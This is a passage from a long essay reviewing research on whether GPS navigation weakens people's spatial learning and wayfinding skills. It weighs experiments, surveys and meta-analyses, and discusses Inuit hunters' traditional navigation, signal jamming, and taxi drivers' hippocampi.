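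Two explanations for the loss recur in this research, with different implications. One is that travellers learn a place by making decisions about their route, and guidance makes those decisions for them. Sugimoto and colleagues cite Bakdash and colleagues (2008), who argued that people learn a layout through active navigation and decision making, and that controlling their own movement is not enough. If that is right, a guided driver who steers and brakes for an hour learns little about the layout, because neither action requires knowing where she is.

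The other explanation is that the device takes attention away from the surroundings. *How does navigation system behavior influence human behavior?* cites Parush, Ahuvia and Erev (2007) for the claim that navigation systems take up most of a pedestrian's attention and so reduce what they learn of the place. An eye-tracking experiment by Hejtmánek and colleagues (2018) in a virtual town gives some support. Miola and colleagues report that the people in it who looked longest at a GPS-like map were the worst at pointing to places and at locating and naming them on a map. Similarly, the people in Kyoto who zoomed in and out more often on the phone tended to lose more accuracy on the way back (r = 0.81).

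Neither result shows that looking at the screen caused the poor learning, because people who are confused about where they are have more reason to look at it and to zoom. The Kyoto correlation also depends on a few people, since most of the group walked back without a mistake.

Most of these participants were students or other young adults in an unfamiliar place, and professional drivers might respond differently. Ying, Dong and Fabrikant (2024), in *How Do In-Car Navigation Aids Impair Expert Navigators’ Spatial Learning Ability?*, studied 24 experienced taxi drivers, all men, to assess the effect of long-term in-car navigation use on how experts learn. They recorded electrical activity from the scalp to measure mental effort and tracked the drivers' eyes to measure attention. These measures could help distinguish a driver who is not looking at the road from one who is looking but not thinking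 about the route. But researchers cannot randomly assign drivers to a career with or without a navigation aid, so it is hard to separate the effect of long use from other differences among the drivers.

### Brain activity on a guided trip

When people watched the films of Soho described earlier, activity in the hippocampus followed the street layout only if they were choosing the route, which fits the idea that decisions matter. Javadi and colleagues also blocked the planned route in some of the films, so people had to find a detour. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex then rose with the amount of searching the detour required, which the researchers modelled as checking every street one step away, then every street two steps away, and so on. Navigation software does a comparable search when it recalculates a route, so its user doesn't have to.

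In a 2025 preprint, *Agency Modulation of Hippocampal Activity During Spatial Navigation*, Lin, Chang and colleagues tested whether choosing one's own path changes activity in the hippocampus. Twenty-one people in a scanner learned two virtual mazes built from photographs of Taipei streets. They moved freely through one maze and followed a guided video tour of the other. They then had up to 90 seconds to reach each target landmark from a starting point.

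People failed less often and arrived sooner in the maze they had explored for themselves, even though on average they had passed only about eight of its twelve landmarks. The difference in speed is better supported than the difference in failures, which would just miss significance on the usual two-sided test. Lin and colleagues appear to have tested only for a difference in the direction they predicted.

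Hippocampal activity was lower when people chose their own path than when they followed the tour. This might surprise someone who thinks guidance switches the hippocampus off, but Lin and colleagues had predicted it from research on rats. When a rat first runs along a new path, many of its place cells fire at many points. After several runs, each cell fires at only a few, so total activity falls while the map becomes more precise. On this view, the low signal in people who explored freely reflects efficient coding. In support of this, the people with the largest drop in activity between landmarks also tended to improve most on the later test.

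This is still an interpretation, because a scanner records a signal pooled over many neurons and cannot show how selectively each one fires. The experiment also does not contradict Javadi's. Javadi and colleagues looked at whether activity rose and fell with the layout of the streets, while Lin and colleagues compared its overall level in two conditions. A brain region can be less active overall and still respond more precisely to the person's surroundings.

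For the same reason, low hippocampal activity on a guided trip would not be evidence of damage. In Lin's experiment, lower activity went with better learning. Both teams measured activity over a short period, and neither measured the size of the hippocampus or tested people again after months of guided travel, so their scans cannot show that the hippocampus shrinks or that people permanently lose any ability. Lin and colleagues suggest that their result might explain how navigation software leads to poor spatial memory, but nobody in the experiment used navigation software.

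### Two years after one walk

Most of these experiments test people within minutes of the trip. In *Lost or lasting?*, a preprint, researchers tested people two years after they had walked a real route once with a map on a mobile device. The map showed prominent landmarks as either abstract pictures or realistic three-dimensional ones. People had forgotten some of what they knew but still did better than chance in several respects.

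A single trip with a map on a screen can therefore leave a memory that lasts for years, which is evidence against the idea that people who follow a device learn nothing. But this map was designed to draw attention to landmarks, and people might remember less after following a voice that announces the next turn. Neither the style of the landmark pictures nor people's spatial abilities or familiarity with the area affected how much they forgot. People who relied more on GPS in daily life remembered distances less well, but the researchers looked for several links and found only this one, so it may be a coincidence. Everyone used the mobile map, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have remembered more with a paper map or no map.

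## Do years of GPS use weaken the ability to navigate?

A driver has lost navigational skill if, with her phone off, she would now learn less about an unfamiliar city than she would have ten years ago. Learning little about a city on one GPS-guided trip is not such a loss. To test for a loss of skill, researchers need people who have used GPS for years and an unfamiliar place that everyone has to learn without a device. Few have run such a test, and the claim that GPS does lasting damage to spatial memory relies heavily on one small study by Dahmani and Bohbot.

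### Fifty drivers and two mazes

Dahmani and Bohbot recruited 60 people aged 19 to 35 in Montreal and analysed the results of 50, all of whom drove at least four days a week. They interviewed the drivers about how many hours a week they used GPS and how this had changed over the years, and estimated each person's lifetime hours from the answers. The drivers also filled in two questionnaires. The GPS reliance scale has seven questions about how often people use GPS in situations such as going somewhere they have been before. The sense of GPS dependence scale has 13 items about how much people feel they need it, such as "I feel anxious when driving without a GPS". These two scales have become the most widely used measure of GPS use, according to *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses*.

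The drivers then learned two virtual mazes without any navigation aid. In one, 12 paths led out from a centre, with pyramids, mountains and a pond in the landscape beyond. The drivers faced two neighbouring paths at a time and had to learn which one hid an object. Once they had learned all six pairs, the researchers paired the paths differently, so a path that had been on the left might now be on the right. A driver who had learned that the object lay just to the right of the pyramids could still find it, but one who had learned to go left on seeing the pyramids would choose wrongly. The test had two rounds of four choices each, and Dahmani and Bohbot took a high score as a sign of a spatial memory strategy.

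The other maze had eight paths and worked like the one Iaria and colleagues used in 2003, in which people collect objects from four paths and then have to remember to take the other four. At the end, the researchers put up a wall that hid the landmarks, which should confuse people who depend on them. The drivers also drew a map of the maze and explained how they had found their way. The researchers used these explanations to score each driver's strategy from 0, for using no landmarks, to 3, for relying on the relations among several.

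Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did somewhat worse on several measures. They scored lower in the first test round of the 12-path maze (r = −0.22), drew poorer maps of the eight-path maze (−0.22), noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26), used fewer of them (−0.21) and had lower strategy scores (−0.20). The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variation that two quantities have in common. At r = −0.2, lifetime GPS hours explain about 4 per cent of the differences among these drivers.

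Other measures showed no link to GPS use. Heavy users learned both mazes as quickly as light users. Errors made when a wall hid the landmarks were also unrelated to lifetime hours of GPS use (r = 0.04), although hiding the landmarks should have affected heavy users less if they depend less on landmarks.

The evidence for the five links is also weaker than it looks. Dahmani and Bohbot tested only for differences in the direction they predicted, so weaker correlations could count as significant. With 50 people, an ordinary two-sided test requires a correlation of about 0.28 in either direction. Only one of the nine correlations they report as significant from this first session, including those for the two questionnaire scales, is that large. It links a stronger sense of dependence to a worse score in the second test round (−0.33).

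Dahmani and Bohbot also ran many tests. Their main table holds 55 correlations between five measures of GPS use and 11 measures of navigation, and they mark 16 as significant. If GPS made no difference, chance would produce about three. All 16 link heavier GPS use to worse navigation, which counts in favour of a real link. But the results are not independent, because the same people took all the tests and someone who notices few landmarks will probably also draw a poor map. A chance quirk in who volunteered could therefore produce many significant results at once. They argue that their statistical method, which repeatedly resamples the data, corrects for the number of tests. Resampling can do that when researchers apply it to all the tests jointly, but they appear to have calculated a separate interval for each correlation, which does not correct for the number of tests.

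### Thirteen people, three years later

A single session cannot show whether anyone's ability has changed. Dahmani and Bohbot had not planned a second one, but about three years later they invited all 50 drivers back. Thirteen returned. Many of the others were students who had moved away or could not be reached. The 13 had not differed noticeably from the others at the first session.

The 13 participants' GPS reliance scores had risen by 5.5 points on average, so they were using GPS more often or in more situations. Their sense of dependence had not risen significantly, though a modest rise could easily go undetected in such a small group. The result fits a pattern in which people use a tool more without feeling that they need it more.

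Dahmani and Bohbot then compared each person's hours of GPS use since the first session with the change in their scores. The table shows these results beside those from the first session. A star marks a correlation they count as significant.

| Measure of navigation | Lifetime GPS hours and score at the first session (50 people) | GPS hours since then and change in score (13 people) |
|---|---|---|
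| 12-path maze, first test round | −0.22* | 0.05 |
| 12-path maze, second test round | −0.08 | −0.68* |
| 12-path maze, both rounds together | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Eight-path maze, map drawing | −0.22* | −0.52* |
| Eight-path maze, strategy score | −0.20* | −0.27 |
| Eight-path maze, landmarks used | −0.21* | −0.32* |
| Eight-path maze, landmarks noticed | −0.26* | −0.57 |
| Eight-path maze, errors behind the wall | 0.04 | 0.02 |

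The correlation of −0.68 is the study's most striking result and its least trustworthy. It would mean that GPS hours share almost half their variation with the change in people's scores, but each score is just the number of correct choices out of four. The interval runs from −0.91 to −0.10, so the true correlation could be close to zero. With so few people, and after adjusting for starting scores and earlier GPS use, an ordinary test needs a correlation of about 0.6 in either direction to reach significance. A true correlation of −0.2 could pass that test only if chance had greatly exaggerated it.

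The link between GPS use and worse scores also appeared in different test rounds at the two sessions. At the first session, lifetime hours of GPS use went with worse scores in the first round and had little to do with the second. In the follow-up, GPS hours went with worse results in the second round and had little to do with the first. Dahmani and Bohbot explain that the second round also tests whether people learn from their mistakes, and they regard a failure to improve as the rigidity typical of stimulus-response learning. But their measure of spatial memory strategy combines both rounds, and the change in that combined score was almost unrelated to GPS hours. The results for map drawing were more consistent, with a negative correlation with GPS use in both sessions.

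Even a strong negative correlation here doesn't necessarily mean that anyone got worse. It would also appear if all 13 people had improved and the heaviest GPS users had improved least, perhaps because they had forgotten more about how the mazes worked. Dahmani and Bohbot call their findings evidence of decline, but they caution against strong conclusions and ask other researchers to repeat the work with more people.

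### Why the drivers' own ratings cannot settle the direction

The paper's title makes a causal claim, that habitual GPS use "negatively impacts" spatial memory. Another explanation is that people who navigate badly use GPS more because they need it. Dahmani and Bohbot reject this because of how the drivers rated their own sense of direction on the Santa Barbara Sense of Direction Scale, which has 15 statements such as "I very easily get lost in a new city". If people used GPS to make up for poor orientation, they reason, heavy users should rate their sense of direction lower. Ratings were unrelated to lifetime hours of GPS use (r = 0.07) and to GPS reliance (−0.01). They were strongly related to the sense of dependence on GPS (−0.58), so the researchers adjusted for them when they analysed dependence.

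This reasoning depends on people's ratings tracking their ability, but in the same data they tracked it poorly. In the eight-path maze, the ratings were unrelated to every measure. In the 12-path maze, people who rated themselves higher learned the paths faster but then did worse on the test rounds (r = −0.25). Dahmani and Bohbot suggest that these people may have had a false sense of confidence. If so, a low rating is a poor way to identify a bad navigator, and the lack of a link between ratings and GPS use is weak evidence about whether bad navigators use GPS more. Someone with a weak spatial memory may use GPS because trips go more smoothly with it, without thinking of herself as a bad navigator.

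The same argument is very weak in the follow-up. Dahmani and Bohbot found no significant link between GPS hours and changes in people's ratings, but the interval around that correlation runs from −0.92 to 0.98, so the result rules out almost no possible correlation.

The follow-up analysis adjusts for how well each person did at the first session, so the result cannot arise just because people who were already poor navigators used GPS more afterwards. Other explanations remain. The researchers measured GPS use and the change in ability over the same three years, so people whose navigation was getting worse might have turned to GPS more during that time. Something else could also have affected both, such as a stressful job that involved driving to many new addresses and left less energy for a long session of maze tests.

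### The pooled studies

Because one study leaves so much uncertainty, it helps to combine many. Miola and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and pooled the results of the 18 that had enough data. They treated three outcomes separately. Environmental knowledge is what people know about a place, tested by pointing or drawing a map, for example. Sense of direction is how people rate their own. Wayfinding performance includes how far people walked and how many mistakes they made.

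| Outcome | Pooled r with GPS use | 95% interval | Variation in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental knowledge | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 | 3% |
| Sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 | 6% |
| Wayfinding performance | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 | 0.5% |

The links between GPS use and both environmental knowledge and sense of direction are statistically reliable but small. If GPS use and environmental knowledge both follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.18 means that about 56 per cent of people with above-median GPS use would fall in the less knowledgeable half, compared with 44 per cent of those with below-median use. Guessing how well someone knows a town from how often they use GPS would therefore be only slightly more accurate than chance.

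None of the three figures is an estimate of what years of GPS use do to a person. Miola and colleagues combined surveys of people's habits with experiments in which people used a device on one trip and then took a test. The experiments measure lost knowledge of one place, so they cannot show whether a skill has weakened. The wayfinding figure comes mostly from people who had the GPS on during the test, so it reflects how well the device works. Miola and colleagues note that there is little evidence on unaided wayfinding after GPS use. The evidence on habits alone is more consistent than the evidence from experiments. All four studies that compared self-reported GPS use with performance on spatial tasks found that heavier users did worse.

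The sense of direction figure has a different weakness, since people usually report both their sense of direction and their GPS use in questionnaires. People who think they get lost easily will naturally say they use GPS a lot, which would produce a negative correlation even if everyone navigated equally well.

Results also vary widely between studies. Given the variation that Miola and colleagues report, the true correlation between GPS use and environmental knowledge in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.45 to +0.1. They rated 69 per cent of the studies as having a moderate or high risk of bias. Dahmani and Bohbot's study was among the seven with a low risk. That rating reflects careful measurement and analysis, but even a carefully run survey cannot show which of two things caused the other. The search was also limited to peer-reviewed publications in English, so it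 would have missed unpublished studies that found no link.

### Larger samples of the young and the old

Some of the largest studies appeared after Miola and colleagues had finished their search. In *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024) tested more than 800 American adults with a mean age of 26 (822 in the abstract, 817 in the methods section). They used Sea Hero Quest, a mobile game in which players study a map, close it and then steer a boat to several checkpoints from memory. Performance in the game predicts how well people find their way in real streets. Participants also answered the seven questions in Dahmani and Bohbot's reliance scale. Yavuz and colleagues excluded the fifth question, about taking new routes to places visited before, from their analysis because they did not believe it measured reliance.

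They expected people who relied more on GPS to take longer routes, but found no such link. The estimate was −0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.03), where a negative figure means shorter routes. The sample was large enough to have a 98 per cent chance of detecting an effect they considered small, and they did find that people who played video games for more hours a week took shorter routes. The one hint of harm is a slightly stronger link between GPS reliance and long routes among women, but the paper reports this result as significant in one place and not significant in another.

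This is strong evidence against a large effect on young adults in general, but it doesn't rule out a narrower one. Yavuz and colleagues point out that their task differed from Dahmani and Bohbot's. Their players learned a layout all at once from a map and saw very few landmarks on the way, while the Montreal drivers had to learn the layout of a maze by moving around in it. GPS users often look at a map on a screen, so they may be well practised at learning a layout from a map but out of practice at learning one by moving around.

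Two studies of how people learn a place while moving through it do find a link. Both used Virtual SILCton, a computer environment in which people follow set routes and then work out where the landmarks lie in relation to one another. Ruginski, Creem-Regehr and colleagues (2019), in *GPS use negatively affects environmental learning through spatial transformation abilities*, proposed a causal chain in which long-term GPS use goes with a weaker ability to rotate objects in the mind and imagine a scene from another position, which then leads to poorer learning of a place. This is plausible because a map that turns with travellers gives them less practice at mental rotation. But Ruginski and colleagues measured GPS use with one question about how often people use it when travelling, and they assumed the order of the chain without testing it. The same correlations would appear if people who are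 poor at mental rotation find maps hard and so use GPS more.

*How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies with 249 people in total, the second of which included a navigation test in Virtual SILCton. People who felt more dependent on GPS navigated worse in the test, rated their sense of direction lower and were more anxious about finding their way. The most common use of GPS was checking travel time and traffic, which good and poor navigators did equally often. People who used turn-by-turn directions more also rated their sense of direction lower. Everyone reported using GPS less in places they knew better.

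These findings may explain part of the disagreement between studies. Topete's dependence scale measures how much people feel they need GPS. People have some idea of how often they get lost, so it is unsurprising that those who feel they need GPS navigate worse. Yavuz and colleagues measured how often people use GPS, which depends on many things other than need, such as wanting to avoid traffic.

Stieger, Volsa and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Cognition in the Field*, followed 217 people in Canada and Australia for two weeks and recorded their use of Google Maps not only from daily questionnaires but also from their phones. They expected people with weak spatial skills to use the app more, but neither measure of use was significantly related to spatial orientation. Two weeks of use may not reflect ten years of it, and people also use Google Maps for purposes other than navigation, such as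 checking a restaurant's opening hours.

If years of guidance weakened an existing skill, older people who use GPS heavily should navigate worse than others their age. Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025), in *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, tested 895 British drivers aged 65 and over, 82 per cent of whom used satellite navigation. Those who used it more often rated their ability to orient themselves lower, but did no worse on any of the objective tests, which covered orientation in a virtual supermarket and memory for pictures. Morrissey and colleagues conclude that confidence in finding the way, more than ability, may determine how much older people use GPS.

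There was one exception when drivers were grouped by the situations in which they used GPS. Those who kept it as a backup in case they forgot a planned route had worse source memory (memory for where or when they came across something) than drivers who never used GPS. Drivers who ran GPS throughout familiar journeys, and so depended on it most, showed no such weakness. This is easier to explain if people with failing memories use GPS as a backup than if GPS caused the failure, though one difference among many comparisons may be a coincidence.

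The older drivers' results are weaker evidence about people who use GPS constantly, because only about one in eight of the GPS users had it on for most or all of their journeys. Morrissey and colleagues also suggest that these drivers had formed their spatial skills before GPS became common. Someone who was 71 in 2021 was in her fifties when cheap devices arrived. Guidance may prevent a 17-year-old from acquiring a skill even if it doesn't weaken that skill in someone who has driven unaided for thirty years.

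In the conference abstract *Does GPS Use Impair Navigation Skills?*, He, Protzko and colleagues (2021) reported a survey of 1,065 adults of all ages that asked about GPS use, sense of direction and anxiety about finding the way. They concluded that the answers were consistent with the concern that relying on GPS hinders younger adults in developing their navigation skills and makes them more anxious as a result. The survey did not test navigation. Like the polls on how people would manage without GPS, it also cannot separate the effect of growing up with GPS from the effect of being young. Repeating the survey in 2035 would help, because the first generation with smartphones will then be approaching middle age. If they are as confident by then as earlier generations were at the same age, GPS is a less likely explanation.

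The Sea Hero Quest results for young adults count somewhat against the idea that GPS stunts navigation skill, because most participants were young enough to have learned to drive with a phone beside them. But the average reliance score was 3.7 out of 5 for women and 3.4 for men, so nearly everyone was a regular user. If moderate GPS use is enough to hold the skill back, comparing moderate users with heavy users would miss the effect.

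### Cause, selection or both

There are three possible explanations for the link between GPS use and poor navigation. Regular use may weaken the skill because people stop practising it. Poor navigators may use GPS more often because it helps them more. Or both may happen: an anxious navigator turns to GPS, gets less practice, becomes less confident and uses it even more. Topete and colleagues describe this loop as possible, and Miola and colleagues consider it the likely explanation.

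There is fairly good evidence that poor or anxious navigators turn to GPS. Topete and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which people who depended more on GPS were more anxious about getting lost, explored less and were more likely to see navigation as a fixed talent. In Montreal, feeling dependent on GPS was closely associated with a low opinion of one's own sense of direction. Among the older drivers, those with less confidence used GPS more, even though their test scores were no worse. All of these patterns could occur without GPS having harmed anyone's ability to navigate.

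There is less evidence that GPS use itself weakens the skill. People learn less about a place on a single guided trip than with a good map, so a long-term effect is plausible if the ability to learn places needs exercise. Besides Dahmani and Bohbot's follow-up, the most direct support comes from Ishikawa's 2019 experiment. According to Topete and colleagues, participants who had used in-car navigation more found their way less efficiently and remembered routes less well, even after allowing for their sense of direction and mental rotation ability. This is a better attempt to rule out selection than the comparison of ratings in Montreal. But the navigation test had only three trials, and people may differ in relevant ways that neither a questionnaire nor a rotation test measures.

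The small correlations could understate the effect of GPS, because differences between the people who use it often and those who don't can hide harm as well as imitate it. Older drivers who use GPS also drive more miles a year, which gives them more practice at finding their way. If GPS weakened their skill while the extra driving strengthened it, frequent users and other drivers might score the same. More surveys can't settle the question, because each could have the same imbalances.

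### The trial that nobody has run

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign people to use GPS or not, then follow them over time. Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues (2018), in *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses*, came closest with the three-month smart-glasses experiment described earlier. They scanned the brains of 33 people before and after, and 17 of them wore the glasses in between. Miola and colleagues report that the glasses made no difference to people's wayfinding or their estimates of direction. However, at about three hours a week, the wearers got some 40 hours of guidance, a small fraction of what a regular driver accumulates over years. With groups of 16 and 17 people, the experiment could also have detected only a large effect.

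A better trial might recruit people who have just moved to a new city or just passed their driving test. Researchers would test how well they learn an unfamiliar place without a device, then randomly assign them to one of three groups. The first would use turn-by-turn guidance on every trip. The second would use only a map with a position dot, so they had to choose their own routes. The third would do as they liked, while their phones recorded how often they used guidance. After a year or more, everyone would learn another unfamiliar place without help, and someone who did not know their groups would score the results.

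If GPS guidance weakens navigation skill, the group that always used it should score lower at the end than the group that used a map. If poor navigators simply choose GPS more often, those two groups should score the same, and in the group that was free to choose, people with low starting scores should use guidance most. If poor navigators rely on GPS and get worse as a result, both the gap between the first two groups and the heavier use by low scorers should appear. The test has to take place somewhere unfamiliar, because people who have planned their own routes for a year will know their own city better even if their general ability hasn't changed.

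The trial would need to be large. If the whole pooled correlation of −0.18 were due to GPS weakening the skill, two groups of equal size would differ by a little over a third of a standard deviation. Detecting that difference four times out of five would take about 120 people in each group. A year of guidance might well have only half the effect of a long habit, in which case each group would need nearly 500. Researchers would also have to persuade several hundred people to give up spoken directions for a year, and use phone data to check that they did.

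A cheaper study would test the navigation skills of several hundred people every year and record their GPS use from their phones, without asking them to change their habits. Researchers could then see whether heavy use in one year predicts a lower score the next among people who started with equal scores, and whether a low score predicts heavier use afterwards. Other differences between heavy and light users could still mislead the researchers, but they would at least know which change came first.

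## What have people gained, what does the lost skill cost, and can it be regained?

If years of GPS guidance weaken wayfinding skill a little, the loss may hardly matter to someone whose phone always works and whose roads are well mapped, but it could kill someone crossing sea ice. The value of the skill therefore depends on where people travel, what they would do without the device, and what happens when the device is wrong.

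### Easier trips, and perhaps more of them

Most obviously, GPS helps people get where they are going. In experiments, people usually find their way better with it, though Ishikawa's walkers did not. Drivers probably gain more than walkers, because they can't study a map while steering. Morrissey and colleagues cite several studies in which GPS reduced the errors older drivers make when they also have to find their way, and evidence that it makes older people more willing to travel to unfamiliar areas.

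Their own survey of older British drivers suggests that such confidence might lead people to drive a good deal more. Drivers who used GPS reported an average of 6,923 miles in a typical year, compared with 5,475 for those who did not. They also drove on slightly more days of the week and went farther from home. This matters because older people who find navigation hard tend to drive less, and many of them depend on the car to see friends, shop and reach a doctor.

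Morrissey and colleagues go further and say that GPS makes up for poor wayfinding. Among the drivers who scored below the median on an orientation test, the 161 who used GPS drove 6,388 miles a year and the 44 who didn't drove 4,994. But that gap of about 1,400 miles is no larger than the gap in the whole sample, and we would expect it to be larger if GPS especially helped poor navigators. In this group, GPS users also went no farther from home than the others.

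The survey can't show that GPS caused any of the extra driving. People who drive a lot, especially to new places, have more reason to use it. GPS users also had more of other gadgets in their cars, such as cruise control and parking assistance, and this was the largest difference between the two groups. They may have had newer cars or liked driving more. A trial that gave GPS to older drivers who had never used it, and recorded their mileage for a year, would be much better evidence.

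Such a trial would have to teach people to use the device. Dickerson (2020), in *Use of GPS for Older Adults to Decrease Driving Risk*, asked 89 healthy people in their sixties and seventies about GPS after they had used it to reach unfamiliar destinations. Those who already knew the technology found GPS significantly easier to use. Most of the newcomers said the experience made them more interested in using it, and they wanted to be shown in person how to change a route or fix problems. Some of the people who would benefit most may be missing out because nobody has taught them.

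### Hunters on the sea ice

Igloolik, an Inuit settlement in the Canadian Arctic, shows both the gains and the costs more clearly than cities do. The anthropologist Claudio Aporta began research there in 1998, travelling with hunters and interviewing them. In *Satellite Culture*, Aporta and Higgs (2005) used the case to ask how GPS affects people's relationship with the land.

Experienced hunters in Igloolik cross sea ice and nearly featureless tundra without maps. They navigate mainly by snowdrifts of a recognisable shape, which the prevailing west-north-west wind leaves pointing the same way all winter. They also use place names, tides, currents and animal behaviour. Boys learned this on journeys, often during tea breaks, when an older hunter would ask them where some place lay. Travelling by dog team was slow and quiet enough for such lessons.

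GPS receivers reached Igloolik in the mid-1990s. About 40 hunters owned one by 1998, though some never used theirs to navigate. Use grew after 2000, when a more accurate public signal made handheld units costing less than $500 precise enough to find a cabin in a blizzard.

The advantages of GPS were obvious to everyone. A young man once spent hours looking for his father's broken-down snowmobile, using his father's spoken directions, and came home distraught. Aporta had recorded its position on a GPS receiver, and with a printed map the young man went straight to it the next day. Walrus hunters chase animals among drifting ice, out of sight of land, and must carry enough fuel to get home. With a receiver they could return in a straight line instead of wasting petrol searching for the coast. Fog had always been the worst problem because it hides every sign a hunter navigates by. Herve Paniaq,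 a respected elder, said he would stop and wait for fog to lift, whereas people with GPS could now keep going.

Following a GPS in a straight line could be dangerous because receivers of that period gave the direction to a destination but had no information about the ice in between. In *GPS gives directions, but what does it take away?*, a 2019 book excerpt, O'Connor retells the story of a search party that set out in a blizzard behind a man with a GPS. An elder named Alianakuluk realised that the course led into ridges of broken ice and towards the floe edge, where the fixed ice meets open water. He took the lead, steered by the snowdrifts, and brought the party to the same destination by a safer way. Other hunters told Aporta that they could recognise GPS users' snowmobile tracks because they were straighter than the old trails.

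The best results came from using both GPS and traditional knowledge. George Qulaut, a hunter in his late forties, described coming home by boat in thick fog with two walrus aboard. His brother-in-law's receiver showed a direct line to Igloolik. His uncle, an elder, agreed that this was the right direction but insisted on following the coast, because he expected floating ice on the direct line. Qulaut concluded that both had been right, and that following the GPS alone would have left them stuck.

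Hunters who already knew the land occasionally used GPS as a supplement, while younger hunters with less knowledge relied on it more. Some young travellers who got lost could not describe their position over the radio to people who might have guided them home, because they did not know the place names or wind directions. Cold also drained the batteries, and in winter the screen could freeze within seconds. At a meeting in 2001, the elders praised the device but feared that it would break at a bad moment, that young people would stop learning, and that inexperienced hunters would follow it onto thin ice.

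Aporta documented in detail how a skilled community uses a device, but didn't test anyone's wayfinding, so this evidence can't show how much skill anyone lost. GPS is also only one of several causes of any loss. Within a few decades, the Canadian government moved families from nomadic camps into a settlement, children went to school, and adults took paid jobs that left only weekends for hunting. Snowmobiles let inexperienced people travel far from home very quickly. Several fatal and near-fatal accidents in the 1990s alarmed the community, but they happened when few people had GPS receivers, and locals blamed snowmobiles as much as the electronics.

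Aporta and Higgs borrow an idea from the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who argued that modern devices supply a result while hiding the work that used to produce it. Central heating, for example, gives warmth without anyone gathering wood. Similarly, a GPS receiver shows the direction without requiring the traveller to look at the snow. Travellers can still look, but they no longer have to, and Aporta and Higgs think this puts the knowledge at risk. They decline to say how important its loss would be to the Inuit.

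### When the directions are wrong or the signal fails

Road maps can be wrong too. In September 2022 Philip Paxson died when he drove off the end of a North Carolina bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. His family sued Google, alleging that its map had directed him across the bridge although local people had reported the collapse. Newspapers regularly report drivers who follow directions into water or along impassable tracks, but we can't tell from these stories whether GPS makes driving more dangerous overall. Nobody has a reliable count of such accidents to compare with the billions of trips made with guidance, and lost drivers had accidents before GPS as well. But a driver who trusts the device more than the view through the windscreen can die from an error that looking ahead might have caught.

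Signal failures are better documented, and most known disruption has affected aircraft and ships. The satellites' signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a transmitter on the same frequency can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them to produce a false position (spoofing). In spring 2024 Finnair suspended its flights to Tartu, Estonia, for a month because the approach to the airport depended on GPS and interference had forced planes to turn back. On 1 September 2025 the European Commission said jamming had affected the plane that carried its president, Ursula von der Leyen, to Bulgaria the day before. The plane landed safely, and a flight-tracking company disputed the account, saying the plane had reported a good signal throughout.

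Ordinary drivers have encountered disrupted GPS signals mainly near wars. In 2024, navigation apps in parts of Israel showed people as being in Beirut because the armed forces were disrupting the signal to confuse incoming weapons. Most drivers can still read road signs or follow a familiar route, so the disruption usually just delays them. No country where nearly everyone carries a phone has had a long, widespread failure, so the effect on people who have never found their way unaided is unknown.

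The most common loss is probably much smaller than any of these and harder to notice. People who know only one route to the shops miss what they might have found on other streets, and they can't suggest a detour when a road closes. Few studies have measured how well people know their own towns, and none has a baseline from before GPS. The surveys described earlier suggest that most people use guidance less near home, which should limit the loss. In an emergency, a town dweller's phone can also make up for some of the missing knowledge by reporting her position to an operator. The young travellers in Igloolik could only describe the land around them over a radio.

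### Taxi drivers' brains and Alzheimer's disease

Research supports quite well the idea that hard navigation enlarges the hippocampus, but only for an extreme kind of navigation. People often cite London's taxi drivers as proof that GPS shrinks the brain, and this idea is the first step in their argument. The second is that the hippocampus is one of the first parts of the brain that Alzheimer's disease damages. They conclude that people who let a device navigate may be exposing themselves to dementia.

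To get a licence, a London taxi driver has to learn "the Knowledge", which covers about 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross and thousands of places of interest. This usually takes three or four years. In *Navigation-related structural change in the hippocampi of taxi drivers*, Maguire, Gadian and colleagues (2000) compared brain scans of licensed drivers with those of other people. The back part of the hippocampus was larger in the drivers, and larger still in those who had driven for longer. A region nearer the front was smaller in the drivers.

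A single set of scans could not rule out that people with a large posterior hippocampus choose to become taxi drivers. Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring "the Knowledge" of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, therefore scanned 79 trainees at the start of their training. Three to four years later they scanned 39 who had qualified, 20 who had not, and 31 people who had never trained. At the start, the three groups had been indistinguishable in their brains and in tests of memory and intelligence. By the end, the posterior hippocampus had grown in the trainees who qualified but had not changed measurably in the other two groups.

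This is strong but not conclusive evidence that adults' brains change when they learn a very large layout. Trainees who qualified may have had an inherited capacity for such growth, as Woollett and Maguire acknowledge, and 18 of those who gave up did not return for a second scan.

Woollett and Maguire's study is much weaker evidence about GPS. It did not examine navigation devices, and the people who never trained lost no measurable hippocampal volume in about three years of ordinary life. The amount of training matters as well. Those who qualified trained for about 35 hours a week over 39 months, or nearly 6,000 hours. Those who failed averaged 17 hours a week over 36 months, or about 2,600 hours, and their hippocampi showed no measurable growth, although they became better than untrained people at judging distances between London landmarks. A commuter who switches off her phone gets far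 less practice than that, and might well learn her city better without any change a scanner could detect.

A larger posterior hippocampus isn't a pure gain either. The newly qualified drivers were worse than untrained people at redrawing a complicated figure after half an hour. In an earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory*, licensed drivers did worse at learning pairs of words. Later, *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments* reported that drivers were also slower to learn where objects lay on a table. In retired drivers, the brain pattern and memory scores seem to move back towards normal. That fits the idea that an unused skill fades, but researchers compared different people rather than following anyone into retirement. Even if the change is real, it is a return to normal, with no sign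 of a decline below it.

*Alzheimer's disease mortality among taxi and ambulance drivers* (Patel, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared 443 occupations using American death certificates from 2020 to 2022, which record a person's usual job. According to Powers Health's *Taxi drivers' brains may leave them less vulnerable to Alzheimer's* (2024), the records covered nearly 9 million people, and almost 4 per cent of them died of Alzheimer's disease. The share was 1 per cent among taxi drivers and 0.7 per cent among ambulance drivers. It was about 3 per cent among bus drivers and 4 per cent among pilots, both of whom mostly follow set routes. Taxi and ambulance drivers still had the lowest shares after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age.

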